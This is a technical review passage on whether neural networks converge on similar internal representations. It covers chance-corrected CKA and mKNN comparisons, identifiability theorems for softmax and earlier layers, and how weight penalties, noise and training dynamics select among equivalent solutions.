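Depth also inflates the scores, because Huh and colleagues, like many others, report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with two layers each have four pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of four would be about one standard deviation above the average. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and the best of those would be a little over three standard deviations above. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so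 both effects inflate their scores.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling. They reassign the captions to the pictures at random, which destroys any real relationship but leaves each model's activations as they were, and repeat the whole analysis several hundred times. Each time they apply the same shuffle to every layer and keep the best pair, just as in the original analysis. The score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed becomes the threshold τ, and the corrected score is

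corrected = max[(score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2. A perfect score stays at 1, and any score below the threshold becomes 0.

They applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. They calculated how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' performance ranking.

| Score | Correlation with performance, raw | Corrected |
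|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with its width bias removed | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in shared neighbours barely changed, while the trends in global geometry mostly disappeared. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared video models with language models. They concluded that models converge in which inputs they represent as near each other. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which is a weaker claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

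After the correction, global similarity no longer grew with model size, but all 204 pairs still had a CKA significantly above chance. Both large and small language models share some global structure with image models, but there is little sign in these results that the large ones share more.

Gröger and colleagues also report that local distances don't match across models. They used a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs, and after correction most pairs of models scored no better than chance. This test is weak because, with activation vectors scaled to length 1 and their narrowest setting, two inputs half a unit apart get about 0.000004 times the weight of an identical pair. Nearly every input then resembles only itself in any model, which leaves almost nothing to compare. A later study of spanning trees gives better evidence on distances.

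### Can the correction remove real agreement?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies have reached conflicting conclusions because they used different tests of agreement. They order these tests by strength. Two models that agree on every distance also agree on the order of the distances, and two that agree on the order share all their neighbours, but the reverse isn't true in either case. Some tests are neither stronger nor weaker than each other, so the ordering branches, forming what mathematicians call a lattice. The Platonic claim is about agreement at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it comes from mKNN, a test near the bottom. The paper's Lattice Representation Hypothesis is that the full set of tests two models pass describes what they share.

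Their objection to the correction begins with an exact formula for the chance level of CKA on any two sets of activations A and B:

chance CKA = √(PR(A) · PR(B)) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) measures a layer's effective number of dimensions. A layer whose variance is spread evenly over 20 directions has a PR of about 20, regardless of how many units it has. Comparing two such layers on 1,024 inputs therefore gives a chance level of about 0.02. Because PR can differ greatly between layers of the same model, the chance level can too.

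When researchers shuffle the captions and keep the best pair of layers, the threshold is close to the highest chance level among all the pairs. But the pair with the highest chance level may not be the pair with the best real score. Suppose the best score is 0.50 for a small model and 0.55 for a large one, while the highest chance level for any pair is 0.10 in the small model and 0.30 in the large one. The corrected scores are 0.44 and 0.36, so the large model now looks less similar. If the best-scoring layers had a chance level of only 0.05 in both models, correcting those layers alone would give 0.47 and 0.53.

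Shi and colleagues found this pattern in several families of language models. The trend is the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with image models, averaged over the image models.

| Family | Trend in best-layer CKA, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The raw score grew faster than the chance level only in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers fixed in advance, either the middle or the final layer, the correction didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that whether global convergence occurs is still an open question.

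The objection is sound in principle. The shuffling test guarantees that two unrelated models will rarely pass, whatever their layers are like, but not that the amount left after subtraction is comparable between a small model and a large one. The evidence has gaps, though. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends come from three models each, too few for statistical significance. Shi and colleagues also predicted that correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed to −0.88.

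The results for the version of CKA with its width bias removed are also hard to reconcile. Its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, so shuffling should hardly affect its trend. Shi and colleagues found that the trend moved by at most 0.06 in the four families they studied, but Gröger and colleagues found that it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues measured trends by size within families, while Gröger and colleagues measured them by performance across all the models, but it isn't obvious why that should make so large a difference.

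Even the trend in shared neighbours depends on whether extreme activations are capped, a detail that is easy to miss. A few units in a Transformer can have enormous activations that dominate the distances, so Huh and colleagues cap the largest values before comparing representations. With the cap, the mKNN between BLOOMZ models and image models, measured halfway through the language model, rises with size (a trend of 0.84). Without it, Shi and colleagues found that the trend reverses to −0.92. Capping is reasonable, but anyone who claims that models grow more alike should show that the trend holds without it or explain why it shouldn't be expected to.

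### Structure and distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raised a different objection. Gröger and colleagues attributed the contrast between mKNN and CKA to locality, since mKNN is local and CKA is global. But CKA also depends on exact distances, while mKNN ignores them, and this difference could equally explain the contrast.

To separate the two, You et al. used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, directly or through others. With n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After correction by shuffling, this score rose with model size much as mKNN did. Across the 204 pairs of models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

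You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log(distance in X / distance in Y)| / τ)

where the distances are relative to the overall spread of each representation and τ (unrelated to Gröger and colleagues' threshold) sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a pair of distances that differ by 10 per cent gets a weight of 0.39, and at τ = 0.01 it gets almost none.

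| Tolerance τ | Share of mKNN that remains | Share of tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter standard was bound to lower the scores, but the rise with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank, which is more telling. Distances between shared neighbours roughly agree, since the first row is about what a uniform mismatch of 17 per cent would produce. But larger models don't seem to be reducing that mismatch.

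The argument that convergence extends to global structure is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree is largely local. It includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, since otherwise adding that link and removing a longer one would give a shorter tree. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by image and language models were nearest-neighbour links. The other shared links, which join separate clusters, were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but their number had no established trend with model size. You and colleagues are therefore right that exact distances are a large part of what fails to converge, but their tree mostly measures nearest neighbours.

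### Larger test sets

The number of inputs also affects the result. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the neighbour test on much larger collections of pictures and captions. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the score falls sharply as the collection grows if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays fixed, and the study concludes that image and language models share only coarse structure.

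Shi and colleagues saw the same fall when they enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384. With k = 10, the typical mKNN score between an image model and a language model dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. A photograph's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in the larger set, so that set is a stricter test of agreement. When k grew in proportion to the set, the score stayed nearly constant.

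The fall in the raw score is also a little misleading, because the score expected by chance falls faster. The raw score was 2.3 times chance on the small set and about 14 times chance on the large one. So image and language models do share some fine structure, but the neighbours they share become a small minority as the set grows.

### Shared attributes

None of this explains why models would agree on neighbours and disagree on the rest. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation based on the idea that networks encode features as directions. In their model, the representation of an input is

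representation = A (Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every network. Each input has only a few of the many possible attributes. M is a list of the weights a network gives the attributes, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A contains the network's direction for each attribute.

Suppose a photograph of a dog on a beach has the attributes dog, sand, sea and daylight. A second photograph with the same attributes will be close to the first in any network whose directions are nearly perpendicular and whose noise is small. A photograph of a dog in a kitchen at night shares only "dog" with the first, and one of an empty beach at night shares "sand" and "sea". Which of these is closer to the first depends on how much weight the network gives to animals and scenery. Networks can therefore agree on close neighbours,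 which share many attributes, and disagree on photographs further away. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this, with explicit bounds on the interference between directions and on the noise.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the account on 30 representations from text, image and mixed models of up to 4 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders, which should recover something like the attributes, usually gave higher mKNN between models than the original activations did, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's average activation raised agreement for every pair. The team also dropped any sparse feature active on more than 10 per cent of inputs, which may have a similar effect, so some of the gain from sparse features may have little to do with attributes.

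If the noise term comes from having too few examples, it should shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, and models should agree more about common words. Language models and text-embedding models did share more neighbours among common words, and the decline towards rarer words closely followed the predicted curve. The decline persisted among words that every model encodes as a single token and within single parts of speech. Fehlauer and colleagues similarly found that retrained language models disagree most about infrequent tokens.

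Bangachev and colleagues dispute two of the earlier explanations. They doubt that the formula for random matrices is much help in understanding real networks, whose activations are highly structured. This is a fair objection to the random-matrix explanation but not to the shuffling test, which uses the models' real activations. They argue instead that wide layers agree more because they have room for attribute directions that interfere less, and the directions their autoencoders found did interfere less in wider models. They also doubt that models converge on pointwise mutual information. A representation with a few thousand dimensions could match a table of these values for billions of items only if the table had a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does.

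### A single rotation, and what is still open

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides evidence that models share more than neighbours, by comparing vectors other than activations. Each word's vector at a chosen layer is the change in activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. For an image classifier, the vectors belong to classes instead of words. A single rotation fitted on some of the words approximately mapped one model's vectors onto another's, including the vectors of words left out of the fitting. Adding a language model's rotated vector for a word to one region of an image also changed the object that a vision–language model named there.

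This match is much closer than shared neighbours would require. It doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, because they compared where models place inputs, while this study compares how changes at a layer affect the output. Models could agree closely on these effects but only loosely on where they place inputs.

The main remaining dispute is whether models' global arrangements of inputs become more alike with scale. Gröger, You, Shi and their colleagues all used the same 1,024 pictures and captions and largely the same language models, released in 2022 and 2023, so their agreement about neighbours isn't three independent confirmations. A better test would use current models, many sizes per family, layers chosen in advance, and results with and without the cap on large activations.

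### Which comparisons hold the data fixed?

Very few tests of whether larger and better models become more alike compare models trained on the same data. In the main experiment, one model learned from images and the other from text. The 78 image models were also trained on a wide range of datasets. Forty-nine of them share one design and one objective but were trained on different images, many of them synthetic. If these make up much of the weak group, the weak models may differ from one another because of their training images rather than because they are weak.

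Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the same data, a set of small labelled photographs called CIFAR-10, and found that the larger networks were more alike than the smaller ones. They measured similarity with uncorrected CKA, so some of that increase could be an effect of width.

Shi and colleagues included four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differ only in seed. Each doubling of the test set cut mKNN by about a third between image and language models, by about 14 per cent between two image models, and by less than 1 per cent between the Pythia seeds. Networks trained on the same data thus share neighbours at a much finer scale than networks trained on different kinds of data. Because the Pythia models are all the same size, the comparison does not show whether larger models are more alike.

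More data doesn't guarantee more agreement either. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, on independent samples from one source. They counted two runs as agreeing if their CKA was at least 0.99. With ordinary gradient descent, no pair agreed, however large the samples. The decoder can undo any stretching of the compressed layer, so the stretching depends on each run's starting weights rather than on the data. With a small penalty on the weights and a few thousand examples, runs agreed reliably. Similarly, Bali and colleagues found that attention heads match better across seeds when training shrinks the weights.

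The training objective can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model of contrastive learning, two standard objectives put distances in the same order but give them different values. Real networks trained on images with the two objectives matched less closely than that, and all 64 pairs failed the test for shared neighbours.

### Statistics or reality?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest reading is that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. The ambitious reading is that they recover the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren argue that similarity between models can't establish the ambitious reading, because it doesn't determine what the models' internal states are about.

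They draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or horse in bad light", and the person was never mistaken. To say that the state means "dog" and that the response to the horse was an error, we need something beyond the correlation between the state and its causes.

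Comparing two models doesn't show what their shared structure represents. Suppose two image models both place huskies near wolves because photographers often find both in snow. Their neighbours would match perfectly, but we couldn't tell from the match whether the models represent a kinship between the animals or a habit of photographers.

The mathematical argument for convergence has the same limit. It shows that certain models converge on how often observations occur together, and it extends this result to the events behind the observations only by assuming that each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. But people photograph and write about weddings far more than laundry, so models of pictures and models of text could agree closely with each other while both overestimate how common weddings are.

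Huh and colleagues have a possible defence, borrowed from the philosophy of science. If models trained on very different observations keep converging as they improve, the simplest explanation may be that the observations have common causes and the models are capturing them. This defence is weaker when the observations are less independent, and the pictures and captions that people chose to put online are not very independent of each other.

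Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a network does with its internal states. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, they hold that a state can acquire a meaning through learning if it reliably helps the system succeed and later parts of the system use it in that way. The experiment with rotated word vectors is closer to this kind of evidence than any similarity score, because the later layers of one model use a vector from another to name an object in a particular part of an image. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues as proving that chance correlations between activations and properties of the world multiply with scale. That proof is actually about scores that compare two models, but Landau and Keren's main argument doesn't depend on it.

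## Does equal performance force equal representations?

Two networks can perform equally well and still represent their inputs quite differently. But if they give every answer the same probability on every input, their last layers usually differ only by an invertible linear map. This no longer holds when the probabilities are very close but not equal, and extending it to earlier layers requires an extra assumption. Equal performance alone therefore can't explain the similarity that researchers measure between trained networks, and some of it must come from which solutions training tends to find.

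### From internals to predictions to scores

A network's internals determine its predictions, and its predictions determine its test score, but one can't work backwards at either step. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a simple recipe for changing a representation without changing a single prediction. Let h(x) be the representation of input x, and let c be the function that the later layers compute from it. Add one more number, q(x), to the representation and have the later layers ignore it:

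new representation = (h(x), q(x))

new output = c(h(x))

If q(x) is 1 for indoor photographs and 0 for the rest, a linear probe can recover q(x) from the new representation, even if it couldn't from the old one.

Sevetlidis proves that a network's predictions determine a property of its representation exactly when every permitted network with those predictions has that property. The answer therefore depends on which networks are permitted, and with no restrictions, predictions determine very little about the representation. A theorem that guarantees convergence has to exclude some networks, including those that compute a number, like q(x), that the output ignores.

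### Exactly equal probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved such a theorem for networks that turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as most classifiers and language models do. Write f(x) for the M numbers in the last layer on input x. Each possible answer y (a label, or a next token) has an output vector g(y), also of M numbers, and

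p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), summed over all answers y′

The theorem needs a diversity condition, which requires M + 1 answers y₀, y₁, …, y_M for which the M differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose two networks have the same M, meet this condition for the same answers, and assign exactly the same probabilities on all inputs. Then f′(x) = A f(x) for every input x, where A is a single invertible matrix.

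The proof takes a few lines. Dividing p(yᵢ | x) by p(y₀ | x) cancels the sum in the denominator, which leaves

log [p(yᵢ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(yᵢ) − g(y₀))

The left-hand side is the same in both networks, so the right-hand side must be too. Put the M differences into the columns of a matrix, L for the first network and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so

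f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x)

and the matrix in front of f(x) doesn't depend on x. The log-odds of M answers thus serve as coordinates for the last layer, and networks with equal probabilities share those coordinates. The condition also excludes Sevetlidis's extra number. If every output vector ignores some direction, the differences can't span the whole space.

Language models usually meet the condition because they have far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the last layer of its smallest version has 768 units, so 769 suitable tokens are enough. Roeder and colleagues add that output vectors start at random and that random vectors are almost never linearly dependent. Image classifiers often fail the condition because K labels give only K − 1 independent log-odds. In Mutlu's digit classifiers, ten labels could fix at most nine directions of the 128-unit layer.

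The two networks can have different depths and designs, as long as their last layers are equally wide and they choose among the same answers. Any linear probe on one network has an exact counterpart on the other, but CKA between the two can still be low because the linear map A needn't be a rotation.

Roeder and colleagues also tested how close real training comes to this ideal. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-unit last layer, the mean canonical correlation between two seeds rose to about its maximum. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks to identify which lower patch came from the same photograph as a given upper patch. These networks became more alike with longer training, more data and wider hidden layers (from 64 to 8,192 units). The layer being compared always had 64 units, so this trend can't be the artefact of wide layers that Gröger and colleagues described.

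They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers correlated more strongly than three earlier layers did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to these four models because their last layers have different widths and they make different predictions.

### Nearly equal probabilities

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities do not force nearly equivalent last layers. They measured how close the probabilities were by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs.

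A small version of their construction shows why. Suppose two networks sort photographs into cats, dogs, trucks and ships, and their last layers have two units. The first network has an output vector of length ρ for each label, pointing at 0 degrees for cat, 90 for dog, 180 for truck and 270 for ship. The second network's output vectors are the same, except that dog and truck are swapped. Each network represents a photograph as a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as that network's output vector for the photograph's label.

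For a photograph of a cat, the first network's scores are ρ for cat, 0 for dog, −ρ for truck and 0 for ship. The second network gives −ρ to dog and 0 to truck. Both prefer "cat" by the same margin and disagree only about which wrong answer is least likely. The KL divergence between them is the same for every photograph:

KL = ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

It falls from 0.12 at ρ = 1 to 0.033 at ρ = 5 and 0.00045 at ρ = 10, but the representations don't change, since ρ affects only the output vectors. The canonical correlations between the two networks stay at 1 and 0, so one direction matches perfectly and the other not at all.

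A probe trained on one network may not work on another, even when both perform equally well. In the first network, a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles. In the second, cats and dogs lie at opposite ends of one axis and trucks and ships at opposite ends of the other, so no straight line can separate the animals from the vehicles. Yet at ρ = 10 both networks give the right label a probability above 0.9999.

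The proof of the linear theorem compares the log-odds of M answers, and on a given input most of those answers may be very improbable. KL divergence weights each difference between the networks by the answer's probability, so differences on improbable answers add little to it. At ρ = 10, the two networks' probabilities of "dog" for a photograph of a cat differ by a factor of about 22,000, but both are below 0.0001.

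Nielsen and colleagues' general construction works whenever there are at least M + 1 answers. In their simulation, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001. They also proved that when each input has only one correct label, two networks can both bring cross-entropy, the usual training loss, arbitrarily close to zero even though no linear map relates their last layers.

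That weakens one proposed explanation of the Platonic results. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that Huh and colleagues saw similar representations across training objectives because those objectives are all forms of cross-entropy minimisation, for which theorists have proved linear identifiability. But real networks only come close to the minimum, which isn't enough to guarantee linear identifiability.

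The construction shows that such pairs exist, but not whether training produces them. Some evidence on this comes from Nielsen and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a two-unit last layer. Images with the same label formed clusters, and the truck cluster was always next to the automobile cluster. Its neighbor on the other side was ships in one network and horses in another. These two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

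Networks with equal losses can learn different arrangements of the same clusters. But the experiment doesn't show this for networks with nearly equal probabilities, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, higher than any value in the simulation. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces some clusters to be neighbours, whereas a wider layer could keep them all apart.

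### Stricter measures of closeness

If KL divergence is too forgiving, a measure that takes improbable answers seriously might restore the guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues constructed one from log-probabilities. Let s(y) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] in the first network, and s′(y) the same in the second. The main part of their distance is

the largest value, over answers y, of SD[log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y)]

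where SD is again the standard deviation over inputs. The full distance also includes the corresponding term for y₀ and a similar comparison with inputs and answers exchanged. If the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. The proof needs a stronger diversity condition, which must hold for every choice of M answers from a set that leaves out only one, and covariance matrices that are invertible.

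The bound is weak in practice. With a two-unit last layer, it is informative only when ε is below 0.25, but the distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55. With 768 units, ε would have to be below 0.0007.

Even where the bound was uninformative, the distance between networks' predictions and the dissimilarity of their representations tended to fall together. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, on an artificial task with points in a plane, and kept the networks that were more than 90 per cent accurate. Wider networks had closer predictions by the new distance and more similar representations, with less variation from pair to pair. This agrees with the effect of hidden width that Roeder and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, though both studies used networks that are tiny by current standards.

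A follow-up by much the same team uses a simpler measure. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the scores f(x) · g(y), known as logits, after shifting them to average zero over the answers. The squared logit distance d² is the sum of squared differences between the two networks' logits, averaged over inputs. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

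where μ is the variance of one network's logits in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. In the example with four labels, the logit distance is √2 · ρ, so it grows from 1.4 to 14 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no probability is ever smaller than some τ, but only by

d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A language model would need an extremely small KL divergence for the result to guarantee anything.

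The choice of measure had a large effect in distillation, where the team trained student networks to imitate a teacher. The images showed birds of 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as a crest colour. The teacher learned to predict both from a ten-unit layer. The students learned only from the teacher's class probabilities or logits. The team then trained linear probes on the students to predict the attributes.

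| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing an attribute at random would be right 3 per cent of the time. The student trained on KL divergence classified birds slightly better than its teacher but lost nearly all the linearly readable information about attributes. The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of their advantage may come from easier optimisation. Still, ordinary training produced a student and teacher with similar performance but different representations.

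Matching logits also has a drawback. Nielsen and colleagues point out that a teacher's scores for very unlikely answers may be mostly noise, and a student that matches them learns that noise.

### Earlier layers

The theorems so far cover only the last layer, where a weighted sum turns the representation directly into scores. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to earlier layers. It also distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal solution has the same representation, up to some simple group of transformations. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. If every optimal network trained on a set of microscope images learned the same representation, but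 it mixed a cell's biology with the batch in which the laboratory processed it, the representation would be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

Their definition allows for error in the representations. A representation f is ε-nearly identifiable if, for any two solutions that minimise the expected loss, some transformation from the group brings f′(x) to within ε of f(x) for essentially every input x. The definition still assumes that both networks have reached the minimum.

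To get from the output back to an earlier layer, write the network as g(f(x)), where f computes the layer of interest and g is everything after it. Suppose the final output is the same in every optimal solution, and that g roughly preserves small distances:

‖a − b‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖a − b‖ for nearby points a and b

Mathematicians call this a local bi-Lipschitz condition. The upper limit stops g from magnifying small differences too much, and the lower limit stops it from merging points. Under this condition, Nelson and colleagues prove that f is nearly identifiable up to rotation, reflection and shift, with

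ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where c and Δ don't depend on the network.

When L = 0, g preserves distances exactly, so two inputs are as far apart in the earlier layer as they are in the output. Both networks have the same output, so the distances in their earlier layers are also the same, and the two representations can differ only by a rigid motion. This conclusion is stronger than the one for the last layer because it rules out stretching. But the guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, because the bound involves a square root. The bound is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1.

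Nelson and colleagues call the condition mild but grant that it is difficult to test. It is plausible for autoencoders, whose later layers must reconstruct the input and so can't merge inputs that differ. Some common ways of stabilising training also push networks towards preserving distances. The condition looks much less mild for classifiers. A good classifier gives nearly the same output for thousands of different photographs of dogs, so its later layers must shrink the distances between them, unless the earlier layers have already done so. A number that the later layers ignore, like q(x), also violates the lower limit, because changing it doesn't change the output.

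Where the theorem applies, the two networks' representations may still differ by a rotation, so their individual units needn't match. Independent component analysis (ICA) can often remove this difference. It first whitens each representation, rescaling it so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which reduces any remaining linear map to a rotation. It then searches for the axes along which the data are as statistically independent as possible. If both networks yield the same axes, only the order and signs of the axes remain undetermined. Nelson and colleagues prove that a small error ε before ICA becomes an error of Kε + K′ε² after it, where K and K′ depend on the variances of the representation and on the version of ICA.

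ICA needs data with preferred axes. Normally distributed data looks the same from every angle once it is whitened, so any axes would do equally well. So ICA doesn't settle which axes to use in the plane with arbitrary axes, where separately trained sparse autoencoders disagreed.

In experiments, Nelson and colleagues found near-identifiability in existing pretrained models, and ICA removed much of the linear mismatch. They then tested structural near-identifiability, which further assumes that the process turning hidden factors into data also roughly preserves local distances, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly. On synthetic benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA separated the hidden factors as well as the best specialised methods. On a large model of cell images, ICA separated biological variation from batch effects, and predictions on new data improved substantially.

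### One function, many hidden layers

Without a condition like Nelson and colleagues', networks that compute exactly the same function can have very different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much these representations can vary in networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged.

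Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the correct outputs are 4x₁ and x₂. One network has the hidden representation (4x₁, x₂) and copies it to the output. Another has (0.04x₁, x₂) and multiplies the first unit by 100. The two networks give the same output for every input, and their hidden layers have a canonical correlation of 1, but their CKA is only 0.06.

Braun and colleagues derive a formula for every pair of weight matrices that minimises the error. They assume a squared-error loss and a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, but nothing about the data or the training algorithm. Moving along this set of solutions, which they call the solution manifold, can change the hidden representation continuously while the output stays fixed. If the hidden layer has spare room, it can also encode inputs that are irrelevant to the task,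 and then there may be no invertible linear map between two solutions. To show how little the task constrains the hidden layer, they took a task about items in a hierarchy and found an optimal network whose representations of the items form the shape of an elephant.

Nobody expects training to produce the elephant. Identifiability theory can't explain why, because, as Reizinger and colleagues note, it assumes unlimited data and complete convergence and leaves out the starting weights and the course of training. Something about training has to favour some solutions over others. (Singular learning theory studies one candidate, a Bayesian preference for simpler solutions.)

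### Penalties on the weights

Penalising large weights is the best-understood way to select among these solutions. In the example, the first input passes through an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b with ab = 4. The sum a² + b² is smallest when both are 2, so the hidden representation (2x₁, x₂) has the smallest penalty. The squared weights of that network add up to 10, compared with 19 and about 10,002 for the other two. Rotating or reflecting the hidden layer doesn't change the penalty, so the penalty determines the representation only up to a rotation or reflection.

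Braun and colleagues prove in general that all optimal networks with the smallest total squared weights have the same table of inner products between inputs, so their CKA with each other is 1. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders, whose representations matched across runs only when training penalised the weights.

A different penalty can select a different geometry. Braun and colleagues also consider optimal networks that minimise the squared hidden activations plus the squared outgoing weights. Suppose x₁ varies a quarter as much as x₂, so that the outputs 4x₁ and x₂ vary equally. The penalty on activations then gives the two hidden directions equal spread, while the penalty on weights gives the first direction half the spread of the second. CKA between the two solutions is 0.86. Networks trained with the same penalty share a geometry, but the task alone does not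 determine either geometry.

### Noise

Noise can have much the same effect as a penalty, but only if it is in the weights. Noise in the inputs affects the output only through the product W₂W₁, which can be the same for many different pairs of W₁ and W₂. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the task, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not.

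A short calculation explains the difference. If one adds independent noise of variance σ² to every weight, the average squared error rises by

σ² · (number of outputs) · (mean ‖h‖²) + σ² · ‖W₂‖² · (mean ‖x‖²) + a constant

where h is the hidden representation. The first term comes from noise in the outgoing weights, which does more damage when activations are large. The second comes from noise in the incoming weights, which the outgoing weights amplify. Among networks that compute the same function, the most robust ones therefore keep both small. Apart from overall scale, that gives the same geometry as the penalty on activations and outgoing weights.

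Training with gradient descent on random batches also adds noise to the weights, so it might favour robust solutions without an explicit penalty. But the calculation assumes independent, equal noise on every weight. The noise from random batches doesn't meet that condition, and it fades once a network fits all its training examples. Any such preference may also act slowly, since Mutlu's pairs of digit classifiers still differed after long training on the same images.

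### The course of training

Networks might also end up alike because they learn in similar ways. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that what happens early in training could help explain why researchers often find more linear similarity than the theorems guarantee. In *When Representations Align*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2024) offer a theory of learning that largely ignores architecture. They assume that the maps from input to hidden representation and from hidden representation to output can be any smooth functions. They argue that the architecture of a large, flexible network then puts little constraint on the hidden representation, and that the theory can describe how this representation changes without following individual weights.

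In experiments, the theory matched some aspects of learning across networks with different designs and activation functions. It also reproduced the contrast between "rich" learning, in which the hidden representation changes to suit the task, and "lazy" learning, in which it stays close to its random starting point and the network learns mostly by adjusting its output layer. This matters for convergence because any similarity between the hidden layers of two lazy networks can't owe much to what they learned.

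Van Rossem and Saxe claim only that certain behaviours are common to flexible networks, and they note that many others depend on the architecture. Even networks whose learning follows the same course can end up with different internals. The attention heads Trott studied emerged on the same schedule with every seed, but in different places in the network.

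## What does singular learning theory predict about convergence?

Singular learning theory (SLT) predicts that networks which learn by Bayesian inference from the same large dataset will nearly all settle on the same kind of solution, the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Their representations can still differ, because many representations may be equally accurate and simple. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which may lead to different solutions than Bayesian inference does.

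### Singular models

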